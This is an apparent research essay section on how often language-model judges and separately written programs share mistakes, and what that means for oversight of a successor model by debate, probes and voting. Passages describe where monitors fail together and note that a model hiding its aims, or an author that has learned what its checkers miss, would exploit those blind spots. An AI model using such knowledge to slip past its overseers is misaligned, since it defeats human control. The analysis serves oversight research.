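Researchers have measured how often language models make the same mistakes, but not yet how often oversight methods do. The measurements on models are relevant to debate and decomposition because the judge in those methods is often a language model. Developers who do not trust a single judge might ask a model from another company to judge the assessment of the successor as well. The second judgment adds less if the two models tend to be wrong about the same things.

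### Measuring shared mistakes

Accurate models often agree simply because they are both right, so how often two models agree does not by itself show whether they share mistakes. Suppose two models each answer 90% of questions correctly and their mistakes are unrelated. They are both right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of questions and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so by chance alone they are right or wrong together on 82%. If each were right only half the time, the figure would be 50%.

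Error consistency, which Geirhos and colleagues proposed in 2020 for comparing image classifiers with people, corrects for this:

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp), with c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂).

Here c_obs is the share of questions on which the two models are both right or both wrong, and a₁ and a₂ are their accuracies. A value of 0 means that their mistakes overlap only as much as chance predicts, and 1 means that they are right and wrong on exactly the same questions. On 1,000 questions, the two 90% models would each make 100 mistakes and share about 10 of them by chance. If they shared 55, they would be both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, and error consistency would be (0.91 − 0.82)/0.18 = 0.5. Raw agreement would rise only from 82% to 91%, even though the models would share more than five times as many mistakes as chance predicts.

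Error consistency treats any two wrong answers as agreement. Two models that missed the same 100 questions would score 1 even if they never chose the same wrong answer. It also ignores how confident each model was. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, address both problems with a measure they call CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement. It uses the same fraction with new definitions of the two terms:

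c_obs = the average over all questions of Σ p₁(o) p₂(o)

c_exp = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × the average of 1/(m − 1)

Here p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities the two models give to answer option o, and the sum runs over all m options of a question. The terms p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities the models give to the correct option. The factor 1/(m − 1) is the chance that two wrong answers match if each model picks among the wrong options at random.

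If a question has two options and one model gives the first 51% while another gives it 49%, their top answers differ, but the sum for that question is 0.50. If they give it 99% and 51%, their top answers match, but the sum is only 0.51. It reaches 0.98 when both give 99%. In the earlier example, if every question has four options and the models put all their probability on one answer, 55 shared mistakes give a CAPA of 0.52 when the wrong answers always match and 0.22 when they never do. A pass-or-flag verdict can be wrong in only one way, so CAPA equals error consistency when the verdicts are definite. Both need an answer key, because the chance term depends on how accurate each model is.

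These measures compare two models at a time. An overseer who accepts work only when every checker passes it also needs to know how often all the checkers are wrong at once. The co-failure rate, β, is the share of questions that every model gets wrong. No method of choosing among the models' answers can be right on more than 1 − β of the questions, because every model gets the rest wrong.

Average pairwise correlation cannot determine the co-failure rate. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves this with an example that needs only three models, A, B and C, and four equally common kinds of question:

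| Question | Models wrong in the first group | Models wrong in the second group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and B | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | B and C | C |

In both groups, each model is wrong on two of the four questions and each pair is wrong together on one, the number expected by chance, so every pairwise correlation is zero. But the co-failure rate is 0% in the first group and 25% in the second. The three methods described earlier, in which every pair passed the same 40 flawed assessments, had the same kind of dependence, which pairwise correlations don't show.

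Which figure to measure also depends on how the overseer combines the verdicts. The first group's co-failure rate is zero, but its majority vote is wrong on three of the four questions, compared with only one for the second group. The co-failure rate matters most when a single flag is enough to stop the work.

### How alike the mistakes are

The largest comparison of models' mistakes uses a simpler measure. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong. One dataset, from Stanford's HELM leaderboard, covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. Each question had three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would match a third of the time. On average, the models matched 60% of the time. The other dataset, from a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face,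 covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, most of which had ten options. There, models matched 42% of the time on average, compared with the 12.7% expected from random choice.

This measure shows how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, but not how often both are wrong. Two models could both miss only ten questions in a thousand and still give the same wrong answer on six of them. The random baseline is also too low to be a fair comparison, because test writers try to make the wrong options tempting. Two students who both miss a question would probably also choose the same wrong option more than a third of the time. Kim and colleagues concede that some wrong answers may be closer to the truth than others, which would make better models more likely to choose them.

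Tempting wrong options don't easily explain all the mistakes that models share. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the HELM questions, and they gave the same answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models. An overseer who used both as judges because they came from different companies would gain little from the second.

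Kim and colleagues then estimated what makes two models more likely to match, meaning that they give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On HELM, coming from the same company added about 2 percentage points, but two models from different companies that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average would match about 74% of the time, compared with 60% for two average models. On the Hugging Face data, a shared company added nearly 7 points and a shared architecture nearly 8, while the same increase in accuracy added 5. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and measured each model's errors against human ratings. The errors of an average pair from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65, though people can reasonably disagree about such ratings.

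Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA, which adjusts for accuracy. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy on two sets of difficult questions. Within each band, they compared each model only with models from other developers, so that models derived from one another would not distort the result. Models in more accurate bands made more similar mistakes.

Those models are now old, but Chen's 2026 measurements of 15 recent models support the same conclusion. On a mix of question sets, the correlation between two models' mistakes averaged 0.53 within a family and 0.46 across families. On a harder set, the averages were 0.40 and 0.38. Choosing a model from a different family therefore reduced the correlation only slightly.

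Forecasting offers a way to measure shared mistakes without multiple-choice options. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of each of 568 events from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. A model's error was its probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The pairwise correlations between the models' errors were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, an average of 0.77. Because the models might have read about some of the events in training, Spiro repeated the analysis without the 154 questions on which all three were extremely confident and right. The average correlation rose to 0.78.

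Spiro concludes that the three models behave like a single oracle with some noise. By the standard formula, n forecasters whose errors have a correlation of ρ are worth n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, which for these three is about 1.2. (Spiro's own figure is 1.3.)

But both models' errors depend on the outcome, so they would be highly correlated even if the models had nothing in common. If two forecasters picked unrelated random numbers around 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.2, for events that happen half the time, their errors would have a correlation of 0.86. This is because both forecasts are too low when an event happens and too high when it doesn't. So the 0.77 correlation doesn't by itself show that the models share a bias. Better evidence is that all three overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Metaculus forecasters were also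 far more accurate on the same questions, so the models missed something that people had found.

### Judges that share the mistakes they are judging

Shared mistakes matter to oversight when one model marks another's work. Goel and colleagues compared 9 judge models with 39 other models, using 8,707 questions that can be answered with or without a list of options. They used the multiple-choice version to calculate how similar each judge was to each model. The models then answered the same questions in their own words, and the judges marked those responses right or wrong without seeing the correct answers.

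Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, with an average correlation of 0.84 between mark and similarity. Some of this correlation is legitimate, because accurate models resemble a good judge and deserve good marks. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 67% of the time. But Qwen2.5-7B had scored lower than Llama-3.1-70B on the multiple-choice version, with 41% against 51%.

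A judge can overrate a related model without recognising or preferring it, because it accepts wrong answers that match its own. Kim and colleagues show this by using one model's answers as the answer key for the others. Suppose that on 1,000 questions the judge is right on 800, the model is right on 600, and both are wrong on 160. If their wrong answers match on 60% of those 160 questions, the judge accepts 96 of the model's mistakes. It also rejects 40 of the model's correct answers because its own are wrong. It therefore puts the model's accuracy at 65.6% instead of 60%. If only a third of the wrong answers matched, the estimate would be 61.3%.

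A model that is better than its judge has the opposite problem. Suppose the model answers 900 questions correctly, including 140 that the judge got wrong, and gives the same answer as the judge on 36 (60%) of the 60 that both got wrong. The judge then credits it with only 796 correct answers. A weak judge of the successor's assessment could similarly flag sound reasoning that it doesn't understand and accept errors that it shares with the author. Its overall pass rate would not show which of these mistakes it was making.

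Differences between models can also help in training. In weak-to-strong training, developers train a stronger model on labels written by a weaker one. Goel and colleagues tried 12 pairs of small models on 15 language tasks. The stronger models began at an average accuracy of 75.1%. The weaker ones, which had been trained for each task, scored 79.2%, and training on their labels brought the stronger models to 82.5%. The gain was larger when the two models' mistakes were less alike. The correlation between gain and similarity was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the gap in accuracy between the models. The stronger models apparently learned new things from the weaker ones. The weaker models correctly answered some questions that the stronger models got wrong even when trained on correct labels instead. Stronger models trained on the weaker models' labels answered 42% of these questions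 correctly.

Goel and colleagues point out that these are correlations. Showing that similarity causes the effects would require making a model less similar to its judge or supervisor without making it worse, which they describe as an open problem.

### Questions that every model gets wrong

Chen measured co-failure directly. The largest test used 67 models from 21 developers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on competition mathematics problems from MATH-500. The models had to write their own answers instead of choosing from options, and a program marked them. All 67 models were wrong on 17 of 330 problems, a co-failure rate of 0.052.

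To predict co-failures from the pairwise figures, Chen assumed that each model has a hidden score on every question and fails when the score falls below a threshold. For each pair of models, Chen chose the correlation between hidden scores that best reproduced how often the two failed together. Chen then simulated all 67 models from these correlations, assuming the scores followed a joint normal distribution, and got a co-failure rate of 0.023, or about 8 problems instead of the actual 17. The gap between the predicted and actual rates was zero for pairs, because the correlations were fitted to them, and grew steadily as Chen added models.

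Chen's explanation is that there are some questions every model gets wrong. This shared blind spot, like the one in the earlier calculation, keeps the co-failure rate above a fixed floor however large the group grows. A joint normal distribution with correlations below 1 has no such floor, so it predicts that at least one model in a large enough group will almost always be right.

The gap between the observed and predicted co-failure rates depends heavily on the fitting method. An earlier version of Chen's analysis used the ordinary correlation between the models' right and wrong marks, and the observed rate was 32 times the predicted rate. With the corrected calculation, it is a little over twice the predicted rate. This smaller gap is based on 17 problems, and the 95% interval for the co-failure rate is 0.030 to 0.081.

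The rate also depends heavily on the kind of task:

| Task | Models | Questions | Questions every model got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 mathematics | 67 | 330 | 17 (5.2%) |
| Hardest level of the same kind of mathematics | 67 | 298 | 13 (4.4%) |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 63 | 5 (7.9%) |
| Graduate science, multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 0 |
| Graduate science, answers in the model's own words | 18 | 79 | 10 (12.7%) |

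The two science rows use questions from the same set, GPQA-Diamond, but Chen removed the answer options for the second. The simplest explanation for the difference is guessing. If 52 models chose at random among four options, they would all miss a question less than once in a million times. A large group will therefore nearly always include a model that answers a multiple-choice question correctly, whether or not any model knows the answer. The 12.7% is less certain than the mathematics figures, because a panel of five language models marked the answers. All the models failed on 3 questions if one judge's approval was enough, and on 19 if all five had to approve.

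A low co-failure rate among many judges would be just as easy to misread, because a verdict on the successor has only two options. Some judge would flag a flawed assessment by luck, and the overseer would have no reason to believe that judge over the others. Chen tested four methods of predicting, from the question alone, which of 15 models to trust. Perfect choices would have beaten the best single model by 4.4 percentage points, but none of the methods achieved more than about a tenth of that gain.

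The best model on MATH-500 solved 83.6% of the problems and missed about 54. No other model solved 17 of those, but at least one solved each of the remaining 37. The models therefore differ in which problems they can solve, though they all fail on some of the same ones. Chen left out dedicated reasoning versions of the models, which might have solved some of the 17.

### Why the mistakes coincide

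Researchers usually name four causes of shared mistakes: training on the same web text, training on data written by other models, shared base weights, and similar human feedback. The evidence is stronger for some of these causes than for others.

Companies train their models on large parts of the same public internet, so the models may learn the same false claims and exaggerated expectations. Spiro offers some indirect evidence. Before ChatGPT's release, the pattern of human forecasting errors across five subject areas had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' pattern. On technology questions, people and models both overestimated the chance of yes by 25 percentage points. This fits the idea that the models learned the bias from human writing. But five subject areas are very few, and for questions resolved after ChatGPT's release the correlation was −0.28. None of these studies trained otherwise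 identical models on different text and compared their mistakes, which would be a proper test.

If Spiro is right, human judges have the same problem. A person who reads the debate about the successor may find the same argument convincing as the model judge does, because both learned from the same writing.

Training data written by other models could spread mistakes more directly. If one developer's model writes a wrong explanation and another developer trains on it, both models can make the same mistake. This could explain the mistakes shared by pairs such as Google's and Writer's models, but outsiders cannot tell because developers rarely disclose the sources of their training data.

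Shared base weights have the clearest experimental support. Developers often fine-tune one trained network, the base model, into several products. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found that traits can pass between models with the same base through data unrelated to the trait. They had a "teacher" model that liked owls write sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. Broader misbehaviour passed on in the same way. Cloud and colleagues report that the effect occurred only when the teacher and student had the same base model. Because they varied the base model, their comparison tests whether sharing one causes the effect, which a correlation between finished products cannot do.

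Models can come to share mistakes when developers use one model to write training data for another. Suppose developers build the model that writes the assessment, the debate judge and the successor from the same base model, and train all three partly on data that an earlier version wrote. All three could pick up a tendency from that earlier version, and nobody would find it by reading the data. A judge built on a different base model would not pick up the tendency this way, but it could still learn mistakes stated openly in the text.

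Researchers still dispute how far the effect extends. Nature Asia's summary of the peer-reviewed version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (*Nature*, 2026), notes that the mechanism is unclear and that the traits tested, such as a favourite animal or tree, were simple. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that related traits tend to pass together, especially early in training. As its title indicates, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains only small matrices added to them. It concentrates on models with public weights because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service, which reliably produced the effect, trains models. If this is right, models that developers train in full may be much less susceptible.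 None of this work measures how many of the mistakes that ordinary models share come from hidden signals.

Human feedback could make models alike by rewarding the same style and the same confident tone. In an analysis they call preliminary, Goel and colleagues found that the link between accuracy and similar mistakes was stronger among instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow requests. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.68 between the errors of agents running the same model, which makes ten such agents equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. The ten together were right 67.6% of the time, and one agent alone was right 70.2% of the time. The paper's title names preference training as the cause, but copies of one model also share their weights and training data, so these figures cannot separate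 the causes. Separating them would require comparing the same model before and after preference training.

Architecture seems less important. Goel and colleagues also studied models not built on the transformer, the standard design, and concluded that changing the architecture may not be enough to make mistakes differ. Kim and colleagues found that mistakes matched more often among models with the same architecture, but such models often descend from the same weights too.

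### Faulty answer keys

Some of these shared mistakes may be errors in the answer key. If the key is wrong, every model that gives the right answer is marked wrong, and they all appear to have made the same mistake. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that all 37 models tested got the same 160 questions wrong on MMLU-Pro, a set of more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. All 37 models gave the same answer to one of these questions, and 36 of them agreed on each of six others. Some of this agreement arose because the test was flawed. Careful benchmarks have this problem too. In June 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI issued a correction to FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics problems.

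A few errors in a benchmark's answer key can make independent models look closely related. Suppose two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly and their mistakes are unrelated. With a perfect key, both would be wrong on about 10 questions in 1,000, and they would give the same answer on a third of those. If the key is wrong on 20 of the 1,000 questions, both are marked wrong on about 28 and give the same answer on 68% of those, which is above the HELM average.

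The effect is much weaker for less accurate models. If the two models are right only 70% of the time, the same 20 bad keys raise their matching rate from 33% to 38%. Faulty keys could therefore make models' mistakes seem to become more alike as the models improve, a trend that Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues both found. Goel and colleagues checked whether harder questions explained the trend and found only a slight effect, but a question with a faulty key need not be hard.

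The objection does not affect all the evidence equally. Spiro's forecasts were scored against actual events, so they had no answer key. Chen kept only programming problems whose accepted reference solution passed the automatic tests used on the models' programs, so the five that every model failed were at least solvable. Chen describes no similar check for MATH-500. If nine of the 17 problems there had wrong keys, the remaining eight would match the prediction, although removing the faulty problems would lower the prediction too. Two mathematicians could probably settle this in a day by working through the 17 problems.

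Faulty answer keys are also less of a problem for the experiments on judges, because these compare the marks that the same judge gives to different models. A faulty key would lower the measured accuracy of every model that gave the right answer, but it could not easily explain why a judge prefers a weaker related model to a stronger unrelated one.

The faulty answer keys also show agreement working as its supporters hope. When 36 of 37 models choose the same "wrong" answer, a reader might reasonably suspect the key before the models. Checking whether the key or the models are right still takes someone who can work out the answer independently. Nobody can do that for the successor's hidden aims, so a unanimous verdict about them could be either correct or a mistake that all the judges share.

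### From models to methods

These studies compare models answering questions, while triangulation compares methods of checking work. The results apply most directly when both methods rely on a language model's judgement. In the earlier example, a second, independent pass raised confidence from 0.82 to 0.95. If the second pass comes from a judge in another model family, and the judges' errors have the 0.46 correlation that Chen measured across families, confidence rises only to about 0.88. This is a rough estimate, because Chen's figure comes from exam questions, which are a quite different task.

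Similar models can make different mistakes when they use different methods. Saldivar and Slivinski's step-by-step and whole-solution judges shared between 14% and 36% of their errors. By comparison, two models that are each 90% accurate, with a correlation of 0.46 between their mistakes, would share about 35%. The tasks differ and Saldivar and Slivinski's counts are very small, but changing what a judge looks at may help at least as much as using a judge from a different company. Goel and colleagues could not test this for debate because their measure works only on questions with fixed options, but they name debate as a natural next step.

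Developers can still use these measurements when they choose judges. They can give the candidates questions with known answers, preferably about experiments and safety tests, and pick a pair that seldom fails together instead of relying on company names. A judge that makes different mistakes is useful only if it doesn't also make many more of them. Chen formed every possible trio from 15 models and found that a majority vote did worse than the trio's best member, by 2 percentage points on average on easier questions and 10 on harder ones, because the weaker models outvoted the strong one. Combinations of different models of similar quality beat repeated answers from the single best model by an average of 2.7 points.

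Interpretability may benefit from models becoming more alike, although the same convergence makes two model judges poor checks on each other. Kim and colleagues cite findings that different networks represent information in similar ways, so that researchers can translate one model's internal representations of text into another's. A probe depends on the successor resembling the models it was trained on, so this convergence could make a probe more likely to work. This is still a conjecture, because models that represent the meaning of ordinary text alike may not represent a concealed aim alike. Researchers could test it by training a probe on one family of model organisms and applying it to another family with the same planted aim.

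## Separately written programs that fail on the same inputs

Software engineers have counted how often separately written programs fail on the same inputs. Nobody has made the equivalent count of how often a debate and a probe pass the same flawed work. The software research is the closest test so far of checking by agreement, because engineers first assumed that separately written programs fail independently, then checked that assumption against a reference answer.

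N-version programming dates from the late 1970s. N teams each write a program from the same specification, without contact with one another. The programs run on the same inputs, and a voter treats the majority's output as correct. If three programs each fail on one input in a thousand and their failures are independent, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

Working out the correct output for thousands of test inputs is slow and expensive, so some engineers also proposed triangulating by running two programs on the same inputs and accepting every output on which they agreed. Two early experiments used this method, and neither could have detected a mistake that both programs shared. By the mid-1980s Airbus had two programs controlling the flaps and slats on the wings of its A310, and Swedish State Railways had two controlling signals around Gothenburg.

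### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program reads up to 100 radar points, checks fifteen geometrical conditions (for example, whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius) and decides whether to launch an interceptor. It outputs 241 true-or-false values, including the launch decision. Knight and Leveson had already rewritten the specification because an earlier experiment had exposed ambiguities in it.

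The students knew why they had to work alone. Each program then had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson gave each program a different set, because a common set would have removed the same faults from all of them. They then ran every program on the same million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a "gold" program, which had passed several million tests in the earlier experiment. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 values was wrong. If the gold program shared a fault with all 27, the comparison would have missed the resulting joint failures, so the true number could only be higher than the number they counted.

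The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%. On average, a program failed on about 700 inputs in a million. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post on the experiment and its successors. In fact, two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs. Three or more failed together on 704 inputs, compared with fewer than one expected under independence, and eight failed together on two inputs.

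If the programs had failed independently, the count would have had a standard deviation of about 11. The actual count was about 100 standard deviations above the predicted number, and anything above 2.33 was enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

Similar teaching doesn't explain the overlap, because it also occurred between programs written 3,000 miles apart. One program written in Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one written in Irvine failed on all of them. If the two had failed independently, they would have shared less than one failure on average.

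About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson describe some of the shared ones as fundamental misunderstandings. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision of the comparison they had to use. More than one student tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, forgetting that 180 degrees also makes a straight line. Unshared faults included ordinary slips, such as typing the wrong index into an array. One such slip caused 1,297 failures.

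Programs could also fail on the same input because of different mistakes. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, traced the failures back to the code and found that apparently unrelated errors in different parts of the solution caused failures on the same inputs, because those inputs were difficult at several points in the problem. So an overseer who reads two methods' reasoning and finds different mistakes can't conclude that the methods go wrong on different assessments.

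### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis, who developed the technique at the University of California, Los Angeles, and several of his former students rejected the result. Knight and Leveson quote their criticisms and answer them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics mainly objected that students working without required standards had written poor programs, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed less often than those in any of the critics' own experiments with published failure rates. In one of those experiments the average program failed on 27% of inputs, although Knight and Leveson conceded that the inputs may have been chosen to be hard.

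The critics also had a study of their own that seemed to show the opposite. Six teams had removed 82 faults from their programs before acceptance, and only one pair of faults was identical. But a voter compares outputs, and programs with different faults can still fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson found no sign that anyone had tested the six programs for that. They added that the study's 64-page specification prescribed algorithms and data structures in detail, so the teams had less freedom to differ than students working from a few pages.

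Mark Joseph, a former student of Avizienis, objected to the definition of failure. Two programs that are wrong in different ways don't outvote a third, so he thought only matching wrong outputs should count. Knight and Leveson answered that a system that can't deliver a correct output when it needs one has failed anyway. They also reported that voting on each of the 241 values separately gave the same results. Joseph's objection would matter even less for oversight, because two methods that wrongly pass an assessment always give matching wrong outputs.

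The best answer to the critics came from repeating the experiment. Teams at four universities wrote 20 programs for NASA, using a process close to the one the critics recommended. A group that included one of the critics analysed the programs and also rejected the hypothesis that they failed independently. *Software reliability experiments data analysis and investigation*, a study of 20 redundant programs, examines both related and unrelated errors as causes of joint failure.

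Some of the criticism still holds. The programs were small, and most were written by students with under a year of outside experience. Knight and Leveson say that their result might not extend to other problems, and they never claimed that the technique was useless. Taking the majority of three programs cut the average failure rate from about 700 inputs in a million to about 37, but it would have fallen to about one if the programs had failed independently.

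### Why strangers make the same mistakes

The students had no contact, so something else must have linked their failures. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already shown in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that the failures of separately written programs will be linked if some inputs are harder than others.

Take all the programs that people might write from a given specification, and let θ(x) be the share of them that fail on input x. Now pick two programs at random. The choice of one doesn't affect the choice of the other, so the chance that both fail on x is θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

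P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The squared average is the joint failure rate that independence predicts. The variance is added to this, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, joint failures are more common than predicted, because when one program fails, the input is more likely to be a hard one, and so the other program is more likely to fail too, even though neither programmer has influenced the other.

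Suppose that half of all programs fail on each of the hardest 1% of inputs, and that no program fails on the rest. The average failure rate is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005, so if failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.005² = 0.000025 of inputs, or 25 in a million. They actually fail together on 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025 of inputs, or 2,500 in a million, which is 100 times as many. The difference, 0.002475, is the variance of θ, and it accounts for nearly all of the joint failures.

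The table compares this case with three others in which a single program is exactly as reliable.

| Share of inputs that are hard | Programs that fail on a hard input | One program fails | Two programs both fail | Majority of three fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equally hard | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.0025% | 0.0075% |
| 5% | 10% | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.14% |
| 1% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.25% | 0.5% |
| 0.625% | 80% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.56% |

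When half of all programs fail on the hard inputs, a majority vote is no better than one program, however many programs vote. When 80% fail, voting is worse than using one program, because the wrong programs outvote the right ones. Eckhardt and Lee prove that voting can't do harm on average if no more than half of the programs fail on any input. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, no more than eight of the 27 programs failed on any input, which fits the large gain they found from voting.

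Even mild differences in difficulty between inputs can greatly increase the number of programs needed. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, about 99% of inputs never cause any program to fail, at most 10% of programs fail on any other input, and the average failure rate is 2 in 10,000. Getting below one failure in a billion by voting takes 17 programs, whereas five would be enough if the programs failed independently.

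A shared blind spot is the extreme case, in which θ is 1 for some class of inputs. Under the model, a class of inputs on which only a third of programs fail will also produce far more agreement on wrong answers than there would be if the programs failed independently.

### The same experiment with coding agents

The Shape of Code describes how researchers repeated the experiment in June 2026 with AI coding agents, which write and run code by themselves. They gave the original missile specification to agents from five vendors and asked for programs in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those 48 never failed across a million inputs.

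Two or more programs failed on 429 inputs, against 115 expected if failures were independent. The ratio of 3.7 understates how alike the programs were, because one very bad program failed on 10,469 inputs, which raised the number of overlaps expected by chance. The 13 Pascal programs had 419 joint failures, against about three expected. Of the 210 pairs among the 21 programs that ever failed, 121 failed on exactly the same inputs, and in 87 of those the two programs came from different agents.

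Most of the shared failures came from one geometry mistake. Two of the fifteen conditions ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many agents computed the circle that passes through all three points. If the points form a long, flat triangle, this circle is far larger than the smallest one that contains them, so the program reports that they don't fit when they do. Another group of failures occurred because the specification doesn't make clear which of two ways to measure an angle programs should use. The two ways are equivalent in exact arithmetic but sometimes give different results after rounding.

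Voting still helped. The researchers took the majority output of every possible group of three of the 48 programs. The mean number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs.

Much of that gain came from outvoting the one bad program, which accounted for more than half of all the failures. Without it, a single program would have failed on about 173 inputs on average, so voting did much less to correct the mistake that many programs shared. The published figures are consistent with about 18 of the 48 programs failing on nearly the same 419 inputs. In that case, a group of three that contained two of the 18 would have been wrong on those inputs even if the third program was correct.

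The agents' programs failed less often than the students' did, but The Shape of Code warns against concluding that agents write better code than people. Later experiments with human programmers also had much lower error rates than the 1986 one. The agents may also have benefited from training data that discussed the specification, which has been in print for forty years. If so, the overlap in their failures could partly reflect that common source. The experiment can't settle whether it does, because it used one problem and one attempt per combination of agent, model and language.

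In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (July 2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues covered many more problems. They had twelve models write programs for 224 programming-contest problems in five languages and with three prompt styles, then discarded the 41% of programs that failed a few basic tests. For each problem, they sampled groups of three and five from the remaining programs and counted a group as reliable if its majority output passed every test.

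| | One program | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reliability | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Share of the gain expected under independence, all groups | – | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Same share, groups from a single model | – | 0.27 | 0.24 |

Mixing models helped most, mixing languages helped a little, and changing the prompt made almost no difference. The last finding supports the earlier doubt about giving copies of one judge different prompts. Mixing models did not always help, since the most reliable pair of models reached 0.97 when combined, slightly below the 0.98 that the better of the two reached alone.

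When Nogueira and colleagues read the faulty programs, they found less variety than the test results suggested. In one problem, about how values connect on a grid, 34 partly correct programs showed 16 different patterns of failure. Yet most of the programs made the same mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring how the values were arranged.

The study has limits. Nogueira and colleagues did not include the largest frontier models, and they deliberately chose problems of middling difficulty, because problems that nearly every program solves or fails reveal little about overlap. Their baseline for independent failures treats all tests as equally hard, apart from separating ordinary inputs from edge cases. By Eckhardt and Lee's argument, some of the excess overlap would appear even if the models had nothing in common except the problem. The overlap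 makes the vote less reliable whichever explanation is right.

### From program versions to oversight methods

In the assessment of the successor, each possible flawed assessment corresponds to an input, and a false pass corresponds to a failure. Some flaws are easy to catch and others are hard for almost any checker. Eckhardt and Lee's formula therefore applies to two checkers of the same kind, such as two debate judges, even if they share no weights, training data or developer. Using a judge from another company doesn't remove the overlap in false passes that comes from some flaws being hard to catch.

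For two different methods, the formula changes slightly. If a and b are their average false-pass rates, then

P(both pass) = ab + covariance of their difficulties,

where the covariance is positive if both methods find the same flaws hard and negative if each is good where the other is weak. In the earlier example, which paired a debate with different second methods, the covariance was plus 2.25 percentage points for a partner with the debate's own weaknesses and minus 2.25 for one with the opposite weaknesses.

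Programmers who work from one specification with similar training are unlikely to write programs whose failures have negative covariance. Debate, decomposition, probes and consistency checks examine different evidence, so a pair of these methods has a better chance of it. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), a review of the field, describes such negative dependence as better than independence and as the goal of deliberately building in diversity. The software experiments are therefore a fair warning about two judges, but they may overstate how often a judge and a probe would fail on the same inputs.

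Shared mistakes about the question itself are more worrying. Three teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a simple protection program for a nuclear reactor. Because of good quality control, comparing the programs' outputs revealed no design faults, only faults caused by gaps and ambiguities in the requirements. Two of those flaws in the requirements produced the same fault in more than one program. "No hidden aims" is a much vaguer requirement than any in a reactor specification. It doesn't settle whether a disposition that the successor doesn't know it has counts as a hidden aim. If every method is built on the assumption that it doesn't, they will agree that a successor with such a disposition passes.

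Keeping teams apart, the usual way to make their methods independent, can make errors in the requirements harder to find. Littlewood and colleagues report that Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted conversation between software engineers and system engineers, an important defence against such errors. Airbus did use separately written software on several aircraft, though their certification didn't depend on it. Similarly, overseers have good reason to keep the probe's result from the debaters, but the people who run the two methods could still agree in advance, and in detail, on what counts as a hidden aim.

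The experiments also had two advantages that overseers of the successor would lack. Knight and Leveson could see the overlap only because they had a gold program and a million inputs, whereas an overseer has one assessment and no reference answer. The experiments' inputs were also random, so hard ones came up only by chance. A successor that conceals its aims, or an author that has learned what its checkers miss, would supply hard inputs far more often. In the worked example, if hard inputs rose from 1% to 50%, the chance that two programs both fail would rise from 0.25% to 12.5%, with no change to either program.

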